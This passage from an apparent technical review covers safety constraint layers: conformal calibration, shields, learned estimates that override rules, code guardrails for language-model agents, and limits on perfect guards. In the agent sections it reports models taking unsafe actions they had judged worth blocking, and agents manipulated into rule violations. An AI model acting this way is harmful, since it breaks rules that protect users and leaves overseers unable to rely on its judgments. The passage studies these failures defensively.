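*Marginal coverage* is the guarantee derived above, and it holds on average over all cases. Suppose that 95% of the drone's images are easy and the intervals cover 94% of them. The other 5% have glare from the sun, and the intervals cover only 14% of those. The average is

$$0.95 \cdot 0.94 + 0.05 \cdot 0.14 = 0.90.$$

The guarantee holds, yet in glare the interval is wrong about six times out of seven.

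*Group-conditional coverage* requires 90% coverage within each group that engineers define in advance. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) describes this as a stronger guarantee. Engineers can achieve it by calibrating each group separately. If glare appears in 5% of images, they would need about 2,000 images to get 99 with glare, and they would have to know that glare matters. Coverage for every possible input is even harder to achieve. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), methods may achieve it under suitable conditions as the amount of data grows without limit, but their performance with limited data can differ substantially.

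A decision-maker often needs to know the coverage among the cases on which the system acts. Suppose the drone flies through a gap only if the model estimates that the gap is wide. This rule selects a disproportionate number of overestimates, because overestimating a gap's width makes the drone more likely to fly through it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far below the nominal rate when cases are selected for their high predictions. If a system acts on a share $s$ of all cases, the miss rate among them can be as high as $\alpha/s$. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and a system that acts in one case out of five, half of the intervals it acts on could miss the true value.

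With a fixed cutoff, engineers can restore the guarantee by calibrating only on past cases that would have passed the cutoff. This is harder with a rule such as "act on the ten most promising cases today", because whether the rule selects a case depends on the other cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines *selection-conditional coverage* for such rules.

The same distinction matters for systems that may decline to answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes methods that control the error rate among the answers a system gives. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, that rate is 20%, although only 2% of all questions received a wrong answer.

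### From a prediction to a set of permitted decisions

A constraint layer usually converts a distance interval into a set of permitted actions by allowing only those that would be safe for every distance in the interval. If the drone's interval runs from 8.2 to 11.8 metres, the layer permits only speeds at which the drone can stop within 8.2 metres. All of these speeds are safe whenever the interval contains the true distance.

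This is stricter than necessary. If the obstacle is really 15 metres away, the interval is wrong but every permitted speed is still safe. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, therefore calibrate the set of permitted decisions itself. Their method, DISC, starts with a family of sets $D(X;m)$ that shrink as a safety margin $m$ grows. Here $X$ is what the system observes, and $A(X,Y)$ is the set of decisions that are safe given the unknown outcome $Y$. For each calibration case, the method computes the smallest margin at which every permitted decision would have been safe:

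$$V_i = \min\{\, m : D(X_i;m) \subseteq A(X_i,Y_i) \,\}.$$

It then takes the $k$-th smallest of these margins, $\hat m$, exactly as split conformal prediction does with errors. If the cases are exchangeable, the theorem states that

$$\Pr\bigl[D(X_{n+1};\hat m) \subseteq A(X_{n+1},Y_{n+1})\bigr] \geq 1-\alpha.$$

In the drone example, the margin needed is the estimated distance minus the measured distance, so only overestimates require a positive margin. If the 90th smallest margin is 1.4 metres, an estimate of 10 metres permits stopping distances of up to 8.6 metres instead of 8.2. Bao and colleagues prove that, for the same family of sets, DISC always permits at least as much as the usual approach.

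The theorem covers every decision in the permitted set at once, so an optimiser can pick any of them without weakening the guarantee. This matters because optimisers tend to choose decisions at the edge of the permitted set. A drone that always flies at the highest permitted speed will fly at an unsafe one whenever the set contains any. But the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across conditions, so the set could include unsafe speeds most of the time in glare. An empty set also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no unsafe decisions.

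Bao and colleagues tested DISC with two families of sets, comparing each with a standard calibration method. In a simulated resource-allocation problem with a 90% target, the DISC sets were entirely safe in close to 90% of cases. The standard sets were safe more often, in one setting almost always, but led to higher costs. In a collision-avoidance task, a vehicle had to stay a minimum distance from a moving obstacle at every step. One standard method always returned an empty set, and DISC found usable manoeuvres more often than the other standard method did.

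A further experiment used 12,500 mathematics problems that a language model had solved step by step. The constraint layer could delete doubtful claims and every claim that depended on them. Without deletions, all claims were acceptable in 81.3% of solutions. With a target of 90%, the simplest version of DISC made 90.4% of outputs fully acceptable but kept the final claim in only 67.9% of solutions. A version that accounted for the problem's difficulty and the number of retained claims kept it in 87.7%, with 89.9% of outputs fully acceptable. The standard methods deleted everything in nearly all repetitions. A fixed automated procedure judged which claims were acceptable, so the guarantee concerns its labels rather than mathematical truth.

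The exact guarantee holds only if engineers fix the family of sets before calibration. If they use the same data to choose the most profitable family and to calibrate it, the calibration cases look safer than new ones. They can either use separate data for each step or accept a weaker guarantee.

Sometimes the only decision is whether to hand over control. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a threshold on the predicted probability of failure for a robot that must not spill a bottle. The robot follows its learned policy while the prediction stays below the threshold. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

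### Adjusting caution after each loss

Exchangeability is often unrealistic for a system that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop this assumption and adjust the system's caution after every outcome. Let $\lambda_t$ be a setting for how boldly the system acts at step $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the loss that follows, between 0 and 1. With a target loss $\varepsilon$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

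$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

A loss above the target makes the system more cautious, and a loss below it makes the system bolder.

The method assumes that some setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ is cautious enough. If the system stays at or below this setting for $K$ steps, its average loss over those steps must be at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens in the environment. If the system also does not start too far below the safe setting, then for every $t \geq K$

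$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_s \;\leq\; \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

The proof adds up the updates to $\lambda$, which shows that the total loss can exceed $\varepsilon t$ only if $\lambda$ has fallen. But $\lambda$ cannot fall far below the safe setting, because losses there are low enough that the updates raise it again. The proof holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

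The bound limits only the long-run average loss. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 1, any other step counts as 0, and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Each crash lowers $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$, and each step without a crash raises it by $0.05\eta$, so 19 safe steps cancel the effect of one crash. The system therefore becomes less cautious the longer it runs without a crash. If $(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta$ is 10 and $K$ is 5, the bound allows up to 65 crashes in the first 1,000 steps.

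A drone that crashes on step 40 has no later steps over which to average the loss. The update also cannot prevent that crash, because it responds only to losses that have already happened. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero would stop the system from getting bolder, but it would prevent the first crash only if the starting setting were already safe. The method is better suited to small, repeatable losses. In one of the paper's examples, it controls the speed of a conveyor belt, and a loss is an object that the robot fails to grasp.

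Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recorded pedestrian movements. The controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. This target allows collisions, since a robot that keeps three metres away for 99 steps and hits someone on the hundredth still averages 2.97 metres. In the simulation, the robot crossed faster than one using an earlier conformal method. It avoided collisions when the learning rate was high enough, but hit people when the rate was close to zero because it adapted too slowly.

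### Shields that have to infer the state

A shield takes the current state as input, but a camera system can misidentify that state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimated state with a conformal set of possible states. Its shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set.

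The test used a simplified version of a task in which an aircraft steers along the centre line of a taxiway. A small simulated robot with a camera replaced the aircraft, and a neural network assigned each image to one of 15 states, each a combination of one of five sideways positions and one of three headings. The researchers collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration.

The paper proves a guarantee for an agent that always knows its state. It assumes that the agent starts safely, that it always has a permitted action, and that each permitted action has a risk of at most $\nu$ if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. Under these conditions, the probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\nu)^{n}$. This bound rises with every step, as it does for other shields that check each step separately.

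For an agent that relies on the camera, the paper aims to show that each permitted action meets the risk threshold with probability $1-\alpha$. This would follow if the calibration images came from the shielded agent, but they come from an agent without a shield, which visits different states. The paper suggests collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves open whether this would establish the guarantee. It also leaves a bound for the whole run to future work.

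In the experiments, higher coverage reduced failures but left the agent stuck more often, because the sets of possible states became larger and there was more often no action that was safe in all of them. For example, if the agent could be near either the left or the right edge, a turn that is necessary in one case may be dangerous in the other. With 95% coverage, the agent could complete more runs than with a shield that used only the single estimate, but with higher coverage it completed fewer because it was very likely to get stuck.

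Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, calibrate confidence intervals for how often the network misreads an image in each true state. A new controller changes how often the aircraft is near the edge, but not these error rates. From the intervals and the history of observations, the shield computes a range of probabilities for the current state. It allows an action if the action's probability of being acceptable is at least $\beta$ throughout that range.

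Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in the safe region for one more step. If the intervals contain the true error rates, which they do with a stated confidence, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. With $\beta = 0.95$, $\gamma = 1$ and 20 steps, this lower bound is 36%. In one taxiing test with these values, 66% of runs avoided failure.

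The same paper compares the two designs in 200 simulated taxiing runs per setting. At its lowest-failure setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so 2% succeeded. The interval-based shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, so 22% succeeded. At less strict settings, the conformal shield completed 25% of runs safely but failed in about three quarters. A simpler shield that used point estimates and the history of observations completed 38%. No shield completed half of its runs safely, although the comparison assumed that the error rates had not changed since calibration.

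A run contains many images, so even a low error rate per image can make at least one wrong set likely. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole runs. Its bound contains, with a chosen probability, the position error at every sampled moment of a run, even if errors within the run depend on each other. The bound still holds only on average over runs, and engineers must know the true state throughout the calibration runs.

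### What breaks coverage

Populations change. If the share of images with glare rises from 5% to 50% in winter, the coverage in the earlier example falls from 90% to

$$0.5 \cdot 0.94 + 0.5 \cdot 0.14 = 0.54,$$

even though neither the model nor the margin has changed. Separate calibration for images with glare would prevent this drop, as long as the images within each group stayed similar. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) reviews other remedies, such as giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Weights of this kind help only if engineers know how the new cases differ from the old.

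Decisions can also change the population. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that stops working because customers alter their financial details to get better scores. Customers may respond to a recalibrated model too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study the common situation in which both the model and outside factors change the population. They find that repeated retraining keeps up with these changes only under certain conditions.

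Some decisions determine whether an outcome is observed. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small constructed example of how learning only from accepted cases can go wrong. The decision-maker accepts only cases of one type, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on these cases pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because the training data include no rejected cases that could correct it.

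A conformal bound calibrated on accepted loans can be valid for future loans that the same rule accepts. It gives no guarantee for the extra applicants a more generous rule would accept, since the lender has no outcomes for people like them. The same problem arises when a constraint layer blocks flights, because nobody finds out which blocked flights would have been safe.

Methods that keep adjusting during use also have this problem, because they typically assume that the true answer becomes known after every step (*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, 2026). The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead requests the answer separately in a small random share of cases. Over $T$ cases, the expected share is $T^{-1/3}$, and coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. For a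 million cases, that means about 10,000 requests. This is practical if a request means asking an expert to label an image. For a loan or bail decision, it may mean accepting people whom the model would have rejected, and for the drone, it could mean flying a route that the constraint layer had blocked.

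## How learned estimates come to override constraints

A constraint layer protects against a learned model's errors only if the layer's rule still holds when the model is wrong. Intervals, cautious sets and conformal margins make a learned estimate more reliable, but the estimate can still determine what the constraint layer allows. Engineers often create such an override unintentionally through the way they connect the model to the constraint layer.

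### A test for overrides

To find out whether an estimate can override a rule, engineers can hold the rule and the facts fixed and vary only the estimate. If the permitted actions change, the estimate is part of the safeguard. In symbols, let $P(s,q)$ be the set of actions that the system lets through in state $s$ when the learned estimate is $q$. The estimate is part of the safeguard if, for some state and some pair of values,

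$$P(s,q) \neq P(s,q').$$

With an absolute shield, the drone in cell 3A may move north but not east, whatever its Q-values are. The Q-values affect only which permitted move it chooses. However, a probabilistic shield with a 3% threshold permits the move north from cell 4A if the estimated gust probability is 2% and blocks it if the estimate is 5%.

A design can be acceptable even if its safeguard includes a learned estimate, but engineers have to treat errors in the estimate as failures of the safeguard, bound them, and check them again whenever they retrain the model. If the estimate can only remove actions from a list that the rule has approved, its errors can make the system too cautious but cannot let a forbidden action through.

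Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, propose a similar experiment to decide which possible futures a self-driving car's world model needs to represent. They hold the task, candidate actions and requirements fixed and add or remove one possible future, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The model needs to represent that future if adding or removing it changes the ranking of the actions, their admissibility, or the evidence the car needs before acting. Only a change in admissibility counts as an override, since a learned estimate is supposed to influence the ranking.

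A simple version of the test replaces the learned model with a program that always returns the most favourable value. Any action the system still blocks is blocked by the rule alone. The test has to include unusual states, especially those in which no action is permitted, because some overrides occur only in such states.

There are six common routes by which an estimate can come to override a rule.

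### The estimate supplies the facts

Suppose a drone must stay at least two metres from every obstacle, and a model estimates the distance from camera images. If the model estimates five metres when the true distance is one, the constraint layer correctly applies the two-metre rule to the wrong distance and permits a move that violates it. Conformal margins reduce such errors but do not eliminate them.

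A lender may forbid loans whose repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income, but use a model to estimate income for applicants without payslips. The limit stays at 40%, but a higher income estimate allows a larger loan.

Ma and colleagues recommend keeping the world model separate from the safety filter that enforces constraints. The world model passes the filter its predicted consequences, its uncertainty and any assumptions it cannot support, and the filter then accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action. Before relying on the predictions, the system checks whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, and whether a backup action is feasible. This separation makes the filter's assumptions easier to inspect, but a filter that uses the predicted distance still depends on that prediction. The checks cannot reveal a hazard that the model does not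 represent, and Ma and colleagues note that better calibration would not either. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

### The estimate decides whether the rule applies

A rule may cover only some situations, and a learned component may determine which ones. Suppose a drone must fly above 50 metres over crowds, and a classifier labels the ground below as crowded or not. If the classifier misses 2% of crowds, the rule does not protect those crowds, even if the altimeter is perfect.

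These failures are hard to find in the system's own records. A wrong distance estimate at least leaves a log entry showing that the constraint layer checked the distance. But when the classifier misses a crowd, the layer never checks the altitude, so the log contains neither a violation nor a blocked action. To find missed crowds, an auditor has to examine a sample of the cases in which the system did not apply the rule.

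### A gain outweighs a penalty

Reward penalties, described earlier as an alternative to shielding, look like rules but work as prices. Let $\hat g$ be the estimated gain from an action, $\hat p$ its estimated probability of a crash, and $\lambda$ the penalty for a crash. A system that maximises expected reward prefers the action to doing nothing if

$$\hat g > \lambda\,\hat p.$$

With a penalty of 1,000, a delivery worth 10 points justifies a crash risk of up to 1%, and an urgent delivery worth 50 points justifies up to 5%. A flight that is too risky for the first delivery can therefore be acceptable for the second, even though its risk is the same. A constraint of the form $\hat p \leq \nu$ prevents this because it does not include the gain. The constraint still depends on the estimated risk, but a penalty also depends on the estimated gain, so overestimating the gain has the same effect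 as underestimating the risk.

A large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty, so raising the penalty does not turn it into a constraint. An infinite penalty would block every action with an estimated risk above zero. Learned models rarely estimate a risk of exactly zero, so the system would hardly ever act.

Limits on average harm can behave like penalties in practice. Many learning algorithms enforce such a limit by adjusting $\lambda$, the weight on estimated harm, during training. They raise $\lambda$ when average harm is above the limit and lower it when average harm is below. At any given moment, the program still trades estimated gains against estimated harm, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ only after the harm has occurred.

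Penalties can be useful alongside a real constraint. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields that also subtract reward for risky actions, which steers the agent towards effective and safe policies. The penalty then affects only the choice among permitted actions, and blocked actions stay blocked however large the gain.

### Good performance loosens the threshold

A risk threshold can change in response to learned information. The same survey describes shields that tighten when an agent approaches unsafe regions and gradually relax to allow more exploration as it becomes more proficient. If the estimate of the agent's competence is too favourable, the shield permits actions that the original threshold would have blocked.

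An agent's good safety record can be misleading evidence of its competence because the shield helped produce it. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 flights without a crash while the shield blocks 5% of its proposed moves. The record is evidence of how the agent and the shield perform together under the strict threshold, but it does not show what the agent would do under a looser one. The proportion of proposed moves that the shield blocks is more informative, since it would fall if the agent had learned to avoid dangerous moves by itself.

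Changing thresholds also affects learning. According to the survey, algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's restrictions stay fixed.

Loosening a shield during a run can make it unsafe, even if every probability is correct. Heck and colleagues' algorithm for constructing shields, described earlier, adds permitted choices one at a time and checks the total risk before each addition. They prove in Lemma 11 that making these additions during a run can allow an unsafe policy, even though every shield in the sequence is safe.

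The two-room problem, with its threshold of one half, shows how this happens. Suppose the agent intends to take the harmful action in whichever room the coin sends it to.

If the coin lands left, the agent proposes the harmful action in the left room. The algorithm checks a shield that permits this action only in that room. The highest total risk is one half, which is acceptable, so the algorithm adds the permission and the action goes ahead. If the coin lands right, the algorithm has not added any permission for the left room, so the same calculation for the right room also gives one half, and the action again goes ahead. The agent therefore causes a disaster however the coin lands.

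When the algorithm waits until the run is over, the agent meets the same shield in both rooms:

| When the shield changes | Harmful action on the left | Harmful action on the right | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the run | permitted | permitted | 1 |
| Between runs: first run | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Between runs: after a first run through the left room | permitted | blocked | 0.5 |

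After the first run, the algorithm adds permission for the left room. It can never also add permission for the right room, because that would raise the total risk to 1. Every later run therefore has a risk of at most one half.

The safety check compares all the ways a run could go, and this comparison is valid only if the same shield applies to all of them. Updating the shield during a run breaks this condition because chance events in the run can then determine which shield the agent faces. Engineers can avoid the problem by updating only between runs, but a system that operates continuously, such as one that manages a power grid, has no natural break. Its engineers would have to define a break and set the total risk they accept before it.

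### No permitted action remains

When every available action breaks the rule, the system uses a fallback. If the fallback is to take whichever action a learned model rates safest, the choice in those states depends on the model's estimate, because the rule no longer distinguishes between the actions.

Suppose a drone in a sudden storm can land, climb or turn back, and all three exceed its 3% risk threshold. The model estimates the risks at 6%, 5% and 8%, so the drone climbs. If the estimate for climbing had been 7%, the drone would have landed. Under a fixed rule to land, it would have landed whatever the estimate. But the ground below may be a motorway, which the drone could have avoided by using a good estimate.

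When the shield permits no action, a fallback that follows the Q-values is more dangerous because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It may also distort learning, because an agent that is unconstrained only in these states can earn more reward by reaching them if the shield's model is imprecise enough to allow it.

The frequency of fallback actions is therefore a useful measure of how much a system depends on its estimates. By this measure, the adaptive shield that Brorholt and colleagues tested on a simulated aircraft depended heavily on its estimates.

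### A search finds the underestimated risks

A risk model can have a low error rate and still mislead a system that searches through many options. Suppose the model misreads 0.5% of dangerous routes as safe. If a planner considers one dangerous route, the chance of a misreading is one in 200. If it considers 1,000 dangerous routes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is

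$$1 - (1-0.005)^{1000} \approx 0.993.$$

| Dangerous options considered | Chance that at least one looks safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If a model evaluates 1,000 dangerous options and its errors are independent, it can misread only about one dangerous option in 100,000 as safe to keep the chance of at least one such error below 1%. If the errors are not independent, this chance is usually lower, but a single flaw in the model can then make many dangerous options look safe at once.

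Whether the planner chooses the misread route depends on its objective. A search for the shortest route is likely to choose it if dangerous routes tend to be shorter, as they are when the danger comes from flying between buildings. Out of 1,000 safe routes and 1,000 dangerous ones, the constraint layer would let through about 1,005, including five dangerous ones that may well be the shortest.

Searching for the lowest estimated risk is misleading for a related reason. Suppose 100 routes each have a true risk of 5%, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates is about zero. The planner picks the route with that estimate and reports almost no risk, although the route is no safer than the others.

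A person who looks for weaknesses has the same effect as a search. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a guard's average error rate does not limit the loss when an adversary chooses the cases. If a proportion $\alpha$ of uses comes from an adversary who succeeds with probability $\sigma$ and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one adversarial use in 10,000, a success rate of one half and a loss of $1 million, this lower bound is $50 per use, however accurate the guard is on ordinary cases.

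Engineers can limit this by searching fewer options, by checking the selected option with a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, or by calibrating for the whole set of permitted actions at once, as the conformal method DISC does.

### When rules conflict on purpose

Some overrides are intentional. A self-driving car must not hit anyone and must not cross a solid line. If a cyclist falls in front of it, the car may have to cross the line to avoid a collision. A constraint layer that treats both rules as absolute would find no permitted action and switch to its fallback.

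Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* for such conflicts in 2019. Each rule assigns every possible course of events a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for no violation. Some rules rank above others, though some pairs may be unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Crossing the line by half a metre to avoid hitting the cyclist is therefore better than staying in the lane, because the rule against collisions ranks above the lane rule.

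*Minimum-violation planning* looks for a route to the goal that breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount. If the planner can reach the goal without breaking any rule, it does so.

Rules will conflict whether or not engineers plan for it, which is a strong argument for ranking them. A ranking settles in advance which rule gives way, and regulators and the public can read it and object to it. If the rules are unranked, what the system does in a conflict may depend on what the programmers found convenient. Under a ranking, unlike a set of penalties, no amount of saved time can compensate for breaking a higher-ranked rule.

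The main objection is that the scores describe what will happen, which the car can only predict. Suppose it estimates the following:

| Plan | Estimated risk of hitting a person | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 0.2% | 0 m |
| Cross the line | 0.1% | 0.5 m |

Under a strict ranking by estimated risk, the car crosses the line. If the first estimate had been 0.05%, the car would have stayed in its lane. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the estimate determines whether the car follows the lane rule. Because even a tiny difference between estimates under the higher rule decides the outcome, lower rules would matter only when the estimates are exactly equal. This resembles Huemer's complaint that moral theories that give some reasons infinite weight make all other considerations irrelevant.

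Engineers could have the car ignore small differences in risk, but then there may be no best plan. Suppose the car treats risks as equal if they differ by less than 0.5 percentage points, and uses the lane rule to choose between plans with equal risks. Plans A, B and C have risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.9%, and the lane rule favours C over B and B over A. B then beats A and C beats B under the lane rule, but A beats C because its risk is 0.8 points lower. Sorting the risks into fixed bands avoids this circle, but a tiny error can then move a plan into another band.

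Ma and colleagues propose keeping physical, social and operational consequences separate instead of combining them into one cost, so that each one's effect on the decision stays visible. They count deadlock from repeated cautious waiting as an operational consequence. They regard it as an open question which differences are large enough that they should change an action.

A narrower design allows exceptions to a rule only under conditions written in advance. The car might be allowed to cross the line if an object blocks its lane and the oncoming lane is clear for 100 metres. The system then no longer compares predicted consequences, although it may still use a learned model to determine whether the lane is clear. For many conflicts, hospitals instead let clinicians override alerts.

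### Fixed checks for software agents

Language-model agents raise these problems in a new form because their rules are often sentences in a prompt. An airline might tell its booking agent not to cancel a flight that has already departed, but give it a cancellation tool that still allows this. The model then supplies the facts and decides whether the rule applies and whether to follow it.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many such rules ordinary program code could enforce instead. These checks, which they call *symbolic guardrails*, can for example compare the customer's identifier with the ticket's owner before the agent cancels a ticket. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% stated no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals that no fixed check can enforce,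 such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

They then examined the rules of three benchmarks, which cover airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and electronic medical records. The medical benchmark had no suitable rules, so the researchers had language models generate them, partly through an automated hazard analysis. Fixed checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, or 74% overall. Simple checks were enough for 88 of these 93 requirements, and the other five needed the more elaborate methods, which track the order of actions or the flow of information.

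The remaining requirements concerned tone (such as staying neutral), forbade invented information, prescribed the order of a conversation, or depended on common sense. For instance, one rule forbids the airline agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. The paper suggests a weaker but more precise version, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that version, but a customer who asks for "my money back" would not get compensation until someone explained the rule.

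In the experiments, the agents received the full set of rules in their prompts, with or without fixed checks on their tools. Another language model played the customer or user. The table compares the share of tasks with at least one violation of an enforceable rule and the share completed successfully:

| Setting | Tasks with violations, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success with fixed checks |
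|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, it broke an enforceable rule in 62% of tasks with the prompt alone. With the fixed checks, violations fell to zero in every setting. The researchers did not need to measure this, because the checks that define a violation also block it. The result applies only to the rules they turned into code, which included 23 of the medical agent's 34 enforceable rules. Most of the other 11 required medical expertise, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

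The results on usefulness are more informative because they could have gone either way. Success rates rose in all four comparisons, but the increases were statistically significant only for the car and medical assistants. The airline benchmark has just 50 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action helps the agent because the error message explains what went wrong, so the agent can try something else.

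A fixed check on a tool avoids one of the six routes, because it runs whenever the agent uses the tool and no learned component decides whether it applies. But the facts it checks may still come from the model. To verify ownership, the researchers added a customer identifier field to the cancellation tool, which the agent fills in. If the agent entered the owner's identifier instead of the customer's, the check would pass even if the customer was not the owner. Taking the identifier from the customer's login would remove this dependence on the model.

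### When the question changes the answer

Some rules require judgement, and developers may ask a language model to enforce them. But a model may recognise that an action is dangerous and still take it. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between recognising and avoiding dangerous actions, using 300 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same task, history and proposed action, but differ in one fact that makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. In one example, the agent is about to upload a file, and the policy either permits or prohibits the transfer.

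This design is the mirror image of the override test. It varies the fact and holds everything else fixed, and a good safeguard should respond. The researchers presented each situation in three ways. They asked the model for a verdict of "allow" or "block", offered it a choice between taking the action and stopping, or let it continue the task freely. The table shows how many percentage points the fact changed the response by, in the safe direction:

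| Model | Verdict | Act or stop | Free continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM judged 59.4% of the unsafe actions worth blocking but took 98.3% of them when it continued freely. The gap remained in pairs where the changed fact was an explicit rule or requirement. GLM's response to that change shifted by 87.2 points when it gave a verdict and by 4.4 points when it continued freely. Qwen's shifted by 94.5 and 79.6 points, respectively.

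A further experiment separated the effect of the request's wording from that of the options offered. Presenting the step as a checkpoint decision made all six models more responsive to the fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Limiting the options to acting or stopping made some models more responsive and others less. Developers therefore cannot predict behaviour by applying a single correction to safety quiz results.

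The results support asking for a verdict separately and enforcing it in program code, instead of trusting the agent to act on what it recognises. But the verdicts were also poor, and DeepSeek's would have blocked only 53.3% of the unsafe actions. A fixed check that read the relevant policy from a database would distinguish the two situations every time, if the fact was recorded there. The benchmark has some noise, since two human reviewers both accepted only 105 of 120 sampled pairs on all criteria. It also covers only the model's first response, so it does not show whether an agent would correct itself later.

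### What a perfect guard would require

Better models would narrow these gaps, but for some rules no guard can be perfect. Amer and colleagues define a perfect guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output of a language model and passes every permitted one. Assuming that the model can produce any finite text, they prove that a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

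An algorithm that decides the rule can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose a perfect guard exists. To classify a text, we can try all prompts and random settings of the model until it produces that text, which must happen eventually. We then give the prompt and the text to the guard, which classifies the text correctly. This procedure is an algorithm for the rule, so the rule is decidable.

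If the rule is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a perfect guard. A guard can still block every forbidden text, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

An algorithm can always check whether a text contains banned phrases, but none can determine for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and, if it finishes, performs the harmful action. A guard that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore also determine whether any computation will finish, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

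The theorem gives little information about how often a real guard fails. Deployed models have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The paper also shows that the theorem sets no minimum on the average error, because for any probability distribution over texts, some guard blocks every forbidden text and rarely blocks a permitted one.

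The paper, a first-version preprint, also has a more practical result about programs that monitor an agent's actions instead of judging its text in advance. If engineers can list the harmful actions, and the monitor checks every action and can stop it, the monitor can enforce the rule perfectly. It only has to recognise a harmful action when the agent attempts one, not predict whether the agent ever will. The fixed checks on airline tools work this way. These checks are not enough when the harm lies in the content of a message or file, because sending a message is an ordinary action. The monitor then has to judge the text before it leaves the system, and if the rule for that text is undecidable, a perfect monitor is impossible too.

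## Rules and learned scores in hospital decision support

Hospital drug-ordering software has long included a kind of constraint layer, which checks each order against rules about doses, allergies and drug interactions and shows an alert when an order breaks one. Some hospitals now also use learned models to score the same orders. Clinicians can often overrule the software, and it records their responses, so researchers can measure how often the final order follows the rule, the score or the clinician's judgment when they conflict.

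A *hard stop* is an alert that blocks the order. A *soft stop* lets the clinician continue after acknowledging the alert or, in some systems, giving a reason. Many hard stops can still be bypassed, for example by calling the pharmacy. If the order stays blocked, the patient usually does not get the drug, which can itself be dangerous.

### A trial of a near-hard stop

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some continued to order them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, in which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tested a stronger measure.

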